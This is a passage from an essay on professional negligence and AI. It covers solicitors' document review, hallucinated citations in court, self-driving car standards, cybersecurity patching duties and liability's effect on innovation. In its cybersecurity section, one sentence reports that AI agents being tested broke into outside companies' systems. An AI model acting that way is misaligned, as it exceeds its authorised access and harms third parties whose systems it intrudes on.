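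### What a competent colleague would have used

The taskforce would compare a professional with a colleague of comparable rank or specialism, so a partner who runs large commercial lawsuits would face different expectations from a trainee or a solicitor who handles house sales. The evidence of what competent colleagues do can change quickly. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, told a legal technology conference that lawyers had been "generally in denial" about AI a year earlier and were now "piling into" it. However, a claimant needs proof about the task in dispute. A firm's use of a chatbot to tidy its emails, for example, does little to show that competent firms use AI to search for evidence. Under *Bolam*, the defendant can also win by showing that a responsible body of colleagues still does the disputed task by hand, provided they have logical reasons.

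Following common practice or professional guidance is not a complete defence. Caroline Hearn, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*, warns that even a widespread practice may fall below the standard of care. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell say in *The evolving standard* that a professional who complies with guidance may also fall below it.

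Besides the radiologist, the taskforce gives two examples of professionals who might be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes one as an auditor whose client has too many similar transactions for people to realistically review one by one. Suppose 20 of a company's million payments are fraudulent. An auditor who checks 500 at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. Software can check all million, but if it wrongly flags one payment in 200, someone has to look into 5,000 innocent ones. The case for a duty to use it is strong only if it can rank its warnings well enough for people to follow up the serious ones.

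The other example is a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes, who fails to advise a client that it "may wish to consider" AI for reviewing large volumes of documents. This duty is weaker than the auditor's because the solicitor only has to raise the option, and the client may turn it down. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that some clients would rather give up the benefit of AI than accept its risks, so they treat explaining the choices competently as the essential step.

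A solicitor who fails to suggest AI for document review could cost the client a lot of money. Before a trial, each side usually has to search its own documents and disclose the relevant ones. Suppose a client has 300,000 documents, and paralegals read 50 an hour at £80 an hour. The review takes 6,000 hours and costs £480,000. If AI with human checks would have cost £120,000, the client has overpaid by £360,000. To recover that sum, the client must prove that a reasonable solicitor would have suggested AI and that the client would have agreed to it. The client does not have to prove that the software would have changed the result of the lawsuit.

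A client who says that AI would have found a decisive document has a harder case, and Hearn calls such claims "highly speculative". But the documents usually still exist, so an expert can test the claim by running the software on them. The client can also claim for a lost chance, which a patient in England cannot do. If the client had no chance of winning £1 million without the document and a 40% chance with it, the claim would be worth about £400,000.

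Judges who manage lawsuits are already changing what counts as a reasonable search for documents. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell describe *Gormsen v Meta Platforms* (2025), in which the Competition Appeal Tribunal let the supervising solicitor choose how to review the documents and declined to treat AI-assisted review as necessarily experimental when people checked its quality and signed it off. The tribunal also accepted that better technology can change the baseline for what is reasonable and proportionate. It did not require anyone to use AI, but its decision makes it harder for a solicitor to justify never having considered it.

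### Careless use

The taskforce's advice to professionals is more about using AI badly than about not using it. It expects a professional to investigate a system before using it for clients, especially if the system is new or its provider is untested, and to make sure it has had enough testing for the task. The professional must also understand the system well enough to explain in broad terms how it works.

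Lawyers may need to tell their clients that they are using AI. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks a lawyer who uses AI to assess a client's chances of winning, without telling the client, is likely to be in breach. Telling the client does not excuse careless work. A solicitor who puts confidential or privileged information into an insecure system is "highly likely" to be in breach, and a court is likely to find a professional negligent for not supervising the system's output. The taskforce gives the example of a barrister who does not review written submissions containing AI errors.

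Professional bodies are also writing rules about the careful use of AI. Mishcon de Reya cite the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, whose guidance on appropriate AI use will probably influence how courts judge surveyors. This guidance helps a client whose surveyor misused AI much more than one whose surveyor never used it. Until professional bodies recommend AI for particular tasks, a claimant who argues that a professional should have used it will have to rely mainly on expert evidence.

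### Costs, ethics rules and speeches

In 2018, Canadian judges discussed the use of AI for legal research when deciding how much of the winner's legal costs the loser should pay. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.*, Justice Whitten objected to the winning side's charges for legal research and thought AI would have significantly cut its lawyers' preparation time. In *Drummond v. Cadillac Fairview*, Justice Perell allowed a charge for computer-assisted research, which he considered necessary to modern practice, and welcomed further advances in AI.

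Neither judge found a lawyer negligent, because neither had to decide what a lawyer owed a client. But such rulings could lead to negligence claims. If a judge disallows ten hours of research because AI would have made them unnecessary, the winning client may have to pay for those hours itself, and it can then cite the judge's opinion that they were avoidable. The rulings also predate the chatbots that invent cases. A judge who estimates today how much time AI would save should subtract the time lawyers need to check its output.

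In the United States, the pressure on lawyers comes partly from ethics rules. Since 2012 the American Bar Association's model rules have advised lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, and most states have adopted that advice. In July 2024 the association's ethics committee applied it to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee thought it conceivable that lawyers would eventually need such tools to do some tasks competently, but for the time being it expected them only to know enough to make an informed choice about using them. Lawyers who use a tool must understand its limits and check its output as carefully as the task requires.

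The opinion also bars lawyers from charging a client for learning a tool that they will use regularly, according to Vaquill's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2026). Lawyers also need the client's informed consent before putting client information into a tool that learns from what users enter. American courts may treat breaking an ethics rule as evidence that a lawyer breached the standard of care, though it does not automatically make the lawyer liable for negligence.

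Vos has pressed English professionals harder than the American committee did. In his *Manchester Law Society speech 8 March 2024*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he asked whether lawyers could show reasonable care if they ignored AI that was "better, quicker and cheaper". Two months later, in his speech to negligence lawyers, he predicted that whole books would be written about which tools are generally available, when reasonable care requires them, and when they are reliable enough to match human experts. According to the Law Gazette, he has since told expert witnesses that ignoring AI is "not really an option" for anyone in litigation.

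His argument is mainly economic. He does not believe clients will pay large sums for work a machine can do for almost nothing. Hearn likewise expects clients to refuse to pay for slow manual review more often than they sue over it. Losing clients to cheaper rivals is not a breach of duty. But if most competent firms adopt AI to keep their clients, experts will eventually testify that competent firms use it, and that practice will become evidence of the standard of care.

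Some senior judges are more cautious. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, reports that Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, calls his approach "relatively conservative". Bell worries about invented material, bias, confidentiality and users who do not understand the tools. Vos answers that people also make mistakes and have biases, and that it would be illogical to hold AI to a different standard.

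### Penalties for unchecked output

So far, courts have punished lawyers for trusting AI too much. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had kept defending the cases after their opponents and the court could not find them.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), an English legal team challenging a council's housing decision cited five authorities that did not exist. Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence* attributes the citations to unchecked AI output. According to Kennedys' *AI*, the High Court held that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them.

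The High Court's insolvency case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) shows that a large firm can make the same mistake. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons, where Hearn had recently stressed the need for supervision, had a 59-page conversation with an AI tool while preparing submissions and letters to the court. According to a summary on Mondaq, the tool began inventing material almost immediately. It also displayed repeated warnings to verify its answers, but the lawyer never checked them against an authoritative source. Colleagues approved and signed the letters, apparently without knowing where the answers had come from. The warnings the lawyer ignored were on record, as they are when a radiologist dismisses an AI flag.

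The client suffered little delay and the firm agreed to pay the extra costs, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine*. A negligence claim would therefore have been worth very little. Courts can discipline lawyers for misleading them even when nobody has lost money, which partly explains why disciplinary cases have arrived before any wave of client claims.

None of these decisions gives lawyers a reason to avoid AI. Perrault writes in the Law Gazette that courts and regulators are applying existing duties rather than creating a separate standard for AI-assisted work. A lawyer who copied a false citation from a textbook without looking it up would also be careless, but that wouldn't be a reason for lawyers to stop using textbooks.

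### How much checking is enough

A lawyer can satisfy both duties by using AI where a competent colleague would and then checking its work. Whether AI is worth using depends on how long the checks take. Suppose researching a point by hand takes ten hours, and AI does it in minutes but a lawyer needs four hours to read the cases it cites. Using AI saves about six hours. If checking took ten hours, a reasonable lawyer could choose not to use it.

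The right check also depends on the task. Lawyers should look up every case they cite, because a single invented one can mislead the court. In a large disclosure exercise, they cannot reread all 300,000 documents without losing the benefit of the software, so they check a sample. Suppose the software selects 50,000 documents, of which 40,000 prove relevant, and sets aside 250,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the rejected documents at random and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant. The software has probably missed about 2,500 relevant documents and found 94% of the total. A court should compare that figure with the share tired paralegals would have found, not with 100%.

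In 2024 Vos expected future machines to produce work that people could check only at great expense, if at all. According to HSF Kramer, the taskforce thinks that in such cases a court might either accept a limit to how much checking a professional can reasonably do or decide that the professional should not have used AI for that task. The first response suits document review, where lawyers can measure the error rate from a sample, while the second suits advice that nobody in the firm is competent to assess.

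### Reasons for not using AI

Cost is a good reason not to use review software in a small case, since no reasonable solicitor would spend £5,000 setting up a system for 200 documents. It is a poor reason when the client would save several times the price, and it weakens as software gets cheaper. In the taskforce's example, the radiologist could have had the tool at reasonable cost, and a solicitor could presumably rely on the same cost limit. Lawyers' time for checking the output does not get cheaper at the same rate, so a firm has a stronger argument about cost if it relies on the checking rather than the subscription.

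Confidentiality is a stronger reason to refuse AI, but only for some tools. Under their own guidance, English judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world, and a solicitor is plainly right to refuse to paste a client's secrets into one. If competent colleagues use a secure system that keeps the client's data private, the solicitor needs another reason to refuse that system. The client's instructions offer better protection. Hearn says that some clients prohibit AI, and a solicitor who has explained what manual review will cost can hardly be negligent for obeying them.

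The taskforce's test mentions rank and specialism but not the size of the firm. A sole practitioner who handles wills would be compared with other competent solicitors who handle wills, and few of them may need AI yet. Vos observed in August 2026 that lawyers choose their tools "according to their means", but he did not offer this as a defence. If a two-person firm takes on a case with 300,000 documents, its size is unlikely to excuse it, because it can hire an outside company to run the review or refer the client to a larger firm.

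Vandercruyssen and Drawbell advise professionals who decide against using an AI tool to think through their reasons at the time instead of reconstructing them later as a general objection to AI. A short file note could be enough if it records which tools the solicitor considered, what they would have cost and what the client decided.

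## Driving and computer security

Courts compare doctors and solicitors with competent colleagues, who may or may not use AI. AI can do the whole job of driving, so a court could compare a human driver with the machine. In computer security, attackers as well as defenders use AI, so a precaution can become necessary even if its price never falls.

### Judging drivers by the machine

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposed changing how the law treats both machines and people. He expects the supplier of a self-driving car to be strictly liable when the car injures someone, while a human driver who caused the same injury would be liable only if careless. He thinks this difference discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Once a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would have courts ask whether a reasonable person would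 have avoided the accident, instead of whether the design was defective. If products liability already depends largely on reasonableness, as Choi thinks, the difference may be smaller than Abbott supposes.

When machines are safer than people and practical to use in their place, Abbott would judge people by what a machine would have done. In his example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour on dry pavement. If self-driving software would have stopped the same car in about 100 feet, a human driver who hits the child would be liable, no matter how alert the driver was.

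Reaction time explains most of the difference. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 59 feet a second. If braking takes 76 feet, software that stops the car in 100 feet has reacted in about 0.4 seconds. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 164 feet and hits the child. Drivers could partly make up for slower reactions by slowing down. At 30 miles per hour, the same person would stop in about 109 feet.

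Abbott presents this as extending the objective standard. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to make allowances for a defendant's below-average intelligence. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later wrote that a "hasty and awkward" man's slips trouble his neighbours as much as guilty neglect would. Abbott thinks we will all be hasty and awkward compared with computers. But a clumsy driver falls below a standard most people can meet, whereas nobody could match the software by trying harder. Human drivers would escape liability mainly where the machine would have crashed too. Abbott accepts that this would make them almost strictly liable, and that insurance would become too expensive for many of them.

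He would not apply the new standard if no suitable machine existed, if the defendant could not get one, if it cost too much, or if there was another overriding reason not to use it, such as a law requiring a human operator. A perfectly safe car that cost $1 million would not change what courts expect of ordinary drivers.

Under Abbott's approach, people are increasingly liable for refusing to automate. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, takes nearly the opposite view. It treats handing a task to a machine that cannot perceive or act as a person would as a failure of care towards others, even when the decision is reasonable, and would hold whoever made that decision strictly liable for the resulting harm.

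### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport minister to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles to allow on the roads. The principles must aim to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer. This part of the Act is not yet in force. According to the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, ministers plan to consult further so that detailed rules can follow by the second half of 2027.

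A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act would let the minister set a higher standard than careful and competent driving, but the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes not to. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that a stricter British rule would depart from a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same human benchmark. It also warns that a higher standard could delay vehicles that could already prevent injuries. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the proposed standard was unambitious for machines that never get tired.

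The department would test how a vehicle behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and interacts safely with cyclists, instead of setting a target such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The minister could raise the standard later by revising the statement, and the revision would take effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objected. But the Act governs only which vehicles may drive themselves, and does not require a court to compare a human driver with a self-driving vehicle.

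### Waymo's safety record

The best evidence on how machines compare with human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives its crash rates per million miles, regardless of fault.

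| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, using crash reports it must file with the federal government. It drew the human rates from police records in the same areas, adjusted them for where its cars drive, and increased the injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. The company has published the data and described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. It could not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

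The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result with its own method. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. It relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

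Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so neither directly tests the British standard. If careful and competent drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate, at 18% of the average, would be 36% of theirs, still 64% lower. The true figure is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

The figures also show why the Department for Transport thinks a numerical target would not work yet. The human rate is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was safer, a new fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, and British trials are far too small for that.

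### The baseline problem

Driving suits this kind of comparison because people and machines do the same task on the same roads. Ramakrishnan argues that the comparison fails for other AI systems, which he calls the baseline problem. He is responding to proposals that developers should pay for their models' "negligence" as employers pay for their employees'. Under these proposals, a court would need a standard for the model's conduct, and a tempting choice is the error rate of people doing the same work.

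That comparison can become circular. If nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, its error rate will be about the same as theirs, so it can never look negligent. Sometimes there is no suitable group of people to compare an AI system with. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, burning the house down. No human occupation combines those tasks, and he sees no principled way to decide which other AI systems would make a fair comparison. He would have courts ask whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing the model.

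A milder version of the problem could affect driving. As more people buy cars that brake automatically, the "human" crash rate will partly reflect their software. The rate will also fall if the worst drivers switch to driverless taxis first, even if nobody else drives more carefully. Abbott's proposal has a different difficulty, because the court must choose which machine to compare the driver with. If one company's car would have stopped before reaching the child and another's would not, the driver's liability depends on which car the court uses. Abbott mentions the customary, average or safest technology as possible standards but does not choose between them.

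### Could it be negligent to drive at all?

A claimant might accept that a driver handled the car well but argue that a reasonable person would have let a machine drive. The law already recognises a version of this argument. In the American case *Roberts v. Ring*, a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. The court held the driver liable and suggested that a person with such disabilities should perhaps not drive.

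Abbott thinks extending this to everyone would be a mistake. He imagines a self-driving car that is ten times safer than a person overall but only half as safe on ice. A careful driver skids on black ice and injures someone. If courts asked only whether self-driving cars were safer overall, she would be liable for driving herself, although the machine would probably have done worse. If they asked about icy roads in particular, she would have to know in advance where the ice was and how the software would handle it. Abbott prefers to compare what she did at the moment of the accident with what the machine would have done.

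In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Days later, Waymo issued two safety recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so its 82% figure is little help in judging whether a person should have driven on one.

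The Hand formula gives another reason to doubt that driving is negligent now. Waymo's figures imply 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles. If each crash causes $100,000 of harm, choosing the driverless car prevents 31 cents of expected harm per mile, or $3.10 on a ten-mile trip. This estimate favors the claimant because it includes crashes that other drivers caused. If the ride costs $10 more than driving, reasonable care does not require it. For a driver so sleepy that a crash is ten times as likely, the expected saving is about $37, and taking the ride becomes the reasonable choice. An ordinary taxi would also be a reasonable choice, so driverless cars change little for people who already should not drive.

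The answer could change if driverless rides became cheaper than owning a car. People would still have to wait for rides and give up the freedom to drive, and Hand counted a bargee's loss of freedom as a burden. Until then, most people can buy only partly automated cars, which need an alert driver. IIHS warns that many people trust these systems too much, so Waymo's record is no evidence of a duty to use them.

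### When attackers have AI too

An unprotected server becomes more dangerous as AI improves, unlike a tumour. AI helps the server's operator find flaws and test fixes, which lowers the burden of taking precautions. It also helps criminals find the same flaws, which makes harm more likely. Even AI agents being tested have broken into outside companies' systems.

Suppose a break-in at an online shop would cause $2 million of harm, and installing an urgent fix immediately, instead of at the next monthly maintenance, costs an extra $20,000 in staff time and lost sales. If the chance of a break-in during the wait is 0.5%, the expected harm is $10,000 and the shop can reasonably wait. If AI cuts the extra cost to $8,000, the shop can no longer reasonably wait, because the fix now costs less than the expected harm. The shop must also act immediately, even at the old cost, if attackers' use of AI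 raises the chance of a break-in to 3%, because the expected harm is then $60,000. Other people's use of AI can therefore make a company negligent for keeping its usual maintenance schedule, even if the company has never bought any AI itself.

American courts apply the ordinary test of reasonable care to companies that lose sensitive data. According to the policy newsletter fathomai, claimants typically point to a precaution the company could have taken but did not, such as encrypting the data or fixing a known vulnerability. A break-in does not prove negligence, because a determined attacker can defeat reasonable security.

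In the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to have security appropriate to the risk. They must consider "the state of the art", "the costs of implementation", and how likely and how serious harm to people would be. This test resembles the Hand formula but refers explicitly to current technology, so a claimant can argue that a whole industry has fallen behind without relying on *The T.J. Hooper*. But because cost is a separate factor, the article does not require every small business to buy the best protection available.

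Article 32 also lists regular testing of security measures among the steps that may be appropriate, so an organisation cannot rely indefinitely on a decision it made years ago. The burden of proof also differs from negligence. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself show that security measures were inadequate, but that the organisation must prove they were appropriate.

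### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that in 2024 researchers found several PHP bugs, which went unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 another group of researchers, with help from AI, showed that attackers could exploit them and warned PHP's maintainers. Leaving the bugs unfixed may have been reasonable in 2024, but better AI made that decision out of date. Anyone who keeps a list of "harmless" flaws now has reason to recheck it when much stronger models appear.

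The maintainers released fixes on 21 October. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, the first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the release. An operator whose site was compromised on 18 October could not have installed the fixes, so a claimant would need to show that the operator had some warning and could have taken another precaution, such as limiting access to the site.

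After 21 October, a monthly maintenance schedule would have been hard to defend for a public website that held sensitive data. A day or two seems a more realistic limit for a company with its own technical staff, who still have to check that the fix does not break the site. A small shop that pays a hosting company to maintain its server could reasonably rely on that company if it had checked that the service included security updates.

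InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes many operators spending the day on more basic questions: whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and whether it had installed properly. An up-to-date list of software costs little and does not require AI, so a court would have little sympathy for a large company without one.

Arghire also notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If a version no longer receives fixes, the server's operator must first move to a newer one, which can take weeks. Even an operator who worked as fast as anyone could in October could be negligent for having let the software get so old.

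Waiting may still be reasonable when the maintainers see less urgency. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that, days after the emergency release, experts disclosed another serious PHP flaw that was not getting an emergency fix. An operator who waited could cite the maintainers' decision much as a doctor cites a clinical guideline, but this defense would be less convincing once attacks had begun.

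### Project Glasswing and the duty to look for flaws

A fix can be installed only after someone has found the flaw. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started giving selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Ramakrishnan quotes the company's statement that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A claimant who says that the model would have found a particular flaw therefore needs a test on the same software, just as a patient who says that AI would have caught something on an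 old scan needs a test on that scan.

Companies outside the programme could not be negligent for failing to use a model that Anthropic would not give them. Companies inside it had greater responsibility because they had special knowledge they could act on. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. After that, a large software company would have found it harder to claim it lacked access to such tools, although it could still point to any security work that the safeguards blocked.

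The duty to search for flaws should fall mainly on whoever can change the code. A bank can reasonably be expected to check the software it writes, but it would make little sense for every website owner to inspect PHP separately. Owners can usually rely on PHP's maintainers to look for flaws, and should concentrate on installing fixes quickly.

A company that searches its software for flaws may find more than it can fix at once. If AI reports 1,000 flaws and the company's engineers can repair 50 a week, the last repair comes after 20 weeks. Until then, the company has a list of known vulnerabilities, which a claimant would use as evidence. The company would have a good defence if it had first fixed the flaws that exposed the most people to harm, and attackers then used one it had sensibly left until later, but a poor defence if a serious flaw in its payment system had waited 20 weeks behind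 trivial repairs.

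## What a rising standard does to adoption, skill and invention

Courts raise the standard of care so that people will take precautions worth taking. The effect on safety depends on how people respond. For example, a doctor may order needless tests for fear of a lawsuit, or a hospital may avoid a better method until others have adopted it.

### More precautions to forget

In 1988 the law professor Mark Grady offered an explanation for why malpractice claims had grown as medicine improved. De Mot and Depoorter (2010) turned his argument into a mathematical model in *Technology & Torts*. The model distinguishes durable precautions, which someone takes once, from nondurable ones, which someone has to remember every time. Buying a dialysis machine is durable, while connecting it to each patient and monitoring the treatment are nondurable. Before the machine existed, patients with kidney failure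 died of the disease and their families had nobody to sue, but now a nurse who forgets a step can be liable for a death.

In De Mot and Depoorter's example, a nurse has to take a $100 precaution 500 times a year, and each omission carries a 2% chance of a $100,000 injury. Four hours of training cost $5,000, and the nurse then remembers 99% of the time. Twenty hours cost $25,000, and the nurse never forgets. The shorter course leaves five omissions a year, with an expected harm of $10,000. Adding up training, precautions and expected harm, the total is $64,500 with the shorter course and $75,000 with the longer one, so the shorter one makes more sense. But the nurse is still liable whenever an omission injures a patient, because courts do not accept forgetting as an excuse, which in effect makes the nurse strictly liable for lapses that even a sensible person would have.

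Liability can cause lapses. A doctor who checks one machine every ten minutes for fear of a lawsuit may forget to check another. Cooter and Porat, in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, add that liability for reasonable lapses distorts people's incentives to take care and can lead them to switch activities when switching is inefficient.

Diagnostic AI involves both durable and nondurable precautions. Setting the software to read every scan automatically is a durable precaution, but a radiologist still has to consider each mark it makes, which is a nondurable one. A radiologist who overlooks 1% of 1,000 marks a year will miss ten, and the hospital's records will show all ten. Better design could prevent some of these lapses, for instance by requiring the radiologist to respond to every mark before filing a report. De Mot and Depoorter expect damages to grow when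 new technology fails to replace nondurable precautions with durable ones, so the number of claims may depend on such design details as well as on accuracy.

More claims do not necessarily mean less safety. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Medical Liability Influenced by Technology* (2004) summarises a report by Peter Jacobson, who found that malpractice liability has grown in close parallel with medical technology. That fits Grady's theory, but we can infer little from it about patients' health. If a machine saves 95 of every 100 patients who would otherwise have died, and careless use kills the other five, claims rise from zero to five while deaths fall from 100 to five.

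Grady himself later found that the law is more forgiving in practice. In *The American Negligence Rule* (2019), he writes that American juries routinely excuse drivers who fail to check a blind spot and surgeons who leave a sponge inside a patient, and that judges increasingly let those verdicts stand. This happens mostly in the United States because most other common-law countries no longer use juries in negligence cases.

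### The early adopter's risk

A hospital can also face liability for adopting a better method too soon. In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), Parchomovsky and Stein argue that when courts judge conduct by custom, they penalise innovators and favour people who copy conventional methods. They imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries. Her method costs the same as the customary treatment but permanently injures 2% of patients instead of 5%. Patients injured by Jane's method can point out that she departed from custom, while those injured by the customary treatment may have no claim.

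The table applies these rates to two clinics that treat 1,000 patients each. Trials have shown the new method is safer, but most clinics still use the old one. Each injury causes $100,000 of harm, and nearly everyone injured by one method would not have been harmed by the other.

| Clinic | Patients injured | Damages under a custom rule | Damages under a cost-benefit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter, new method | 20 | $2 million | Nothing |
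| Late adopter, old method | 50 | Nothing | $5 million |

Under the custom rule, the early adopter pays $2 million even though it injured 30 fewer people. Every clinic is better off waiting for the others to switch, and if they all wait, the custom never changes. The cost-benefit rule makes the late adopter pay instead. The early adopter might owe nothing even under the custom rule, because patients must show that the departure from custom harmed them. They could not show this if the new method injured only patients whom the old one would also have injured.

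Few courts now apply custom this strictly. In England, *Bolam* would probably protect both clinics. Berz thinks *Bolitho*'s requirement of logical reasons avoids the problem Parchomovsky and Stein describe. But until a court finds the old method illogical, the late adopter has no legal reason to change.

With AI, the risk falls mainly on hospitals that replace a customary step with software. A breast-screening programme departs from custom if it uses software instead of the second radiologist, but not if it adds software to its usual two readings. Parchomovsky and Stein expect innovators to respond by making small improvements to conventional methods instead of attempting breakthroughs. For medical AI, that would mean more products that confirm what doctors already think. Liability law already encourages doctors to use AI in this way.

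One of their reforms would end custom's special status and have courts compare costs and benefits directly. They accept that custom makes cases easier to decide and protects defendants from jurors' biases, but think a single successful medical innovation could outweigh those advantages. The other reform would treat innovations as if they were already customary.

### Evidence from medical patents

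*Torts v Technology* (2016) disputes the claim that American tort law discourages invention, arguing that the law has features that accommodate new technology. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) tested the claim using patents from 1985 to 2005, a period when some states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. If fear of lawsuits held back invention, the caps should have increased the number of patents.

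Instead, the caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%, and most of the fall came after five years. Galasso and Luo suggest that doctors buy some devices to avoid being sued, so they buy fewer when lawsuits are less costly, and inventors have less reason to develop them. The effect was strongest in fields with many claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics. The caps had no significant effect on either the most or the least valuable patents, judged by how often later patents cited them.

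These results are good evidence against the view that liability generally discourages medical invention. They are weaker evidence about custom, because a cap reduces damages for early and late adopters alike. A patent count also does not show whether patients benefited from the devices.

### When the standard should follow new technology

A court that applies a cost-benefit rule needs to know what adoption would cost. It can easily find out the price of software, but not how much installing it would disrupt a particular hospital. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014), in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, show that when courts cannot verify adoption costs, even a well-chosen negligence standard cannot produce the best decisions, and people may adopt too much or too little. They propose making the standard depend on which technology a person uses, and biasing it upwards if the new technology reduces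 expected harm and downwards if the technology increases it.

A bias might help with the tool that costs $35 per scan and prevents $50 of harm. A hospital that already meets the standard of care is not liable for the tumours it still misses, so if it buys the tool, it bears the $35 cost while its patients get the $50 benefit. Demanding more of hospitals that keep the old method would give them a reason to switch. The opposite problem arises if new software lets a hospital employ fewer radiologists but misses slightly more tumours. The hospital keeps the savings while patients bear the harm, so it may adopt the software too readily. A standard that was slow to change would at least not push other hospitals to adopt it too.

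In an earlier version, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013) recommend strict liability where the person causing the harm can adopt a safer technology, and negligence where the victim can. A strictly liable hospital would pay either $35 for the tool or $50 for the harm, and it knows its own costs better than a court does. But if patients had to prove that the tool would have saved them, many would still recover nothing, and the hospital would again have too little reason to buy it.

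The same version favours judging people mainly by the safety they achieve rather than the effort they make. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI did less reading work and still found more cancers. A court that looked at results would let the screening programme keep the time it had saved, which is one of the main reasons to adopt AI, whereas a court that counted the minutes spent on each scan might call the radiologists careless.

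### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Insurers usually pay the damages, but being sued also takes up doctors' time, causes them stress and harms their reputations. Galasso and Luo cite data from one large insurer showing that the average doctor spends 50.7 months of a 40-year career with an unresolved malpractice claim.

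Some of the best evidence on the cost of defensive medicine comes from a 1996 study by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan. It looked at patients with serious heart disease on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. When states limited liability, spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications. Much of the extra treatment had apparently done little good. However, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that caps on damages led doctors to perform more caesarean sections, so more liability does not always mean more treatment.

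False alarms from AI could make defensive medicine more expensive. If software wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 scans, it produces 500 false alarms. If radiologists are too afraid of liability to dismiss any of them and order an $800 follow-up scan for each, the follow-ups cost $400,000, or $40 per original scan. If the software itself costs $20 per scan and prevents $50 of harm, the follow-ups make a worthwhile tool wasteful by raising the total cost to $60. The extra scans could also become customary, and then a radiologist who rightly thought one unnecessary would take a legal risk by skipping it.

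Raising the standard can also improve care. Galasso and Luo cite Michael Frakes's finding that doctors' use of various treatments and tests changed substantially when states began judging them by national instead of local standards. In a later study, Frakes and Anupam Jena found that changes in clinical standards can lead to better care. Doctors respond to what the law expects of them, so patients gain from a higher standard only if the practice it requires is better.

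### Losing the skill to work without AI

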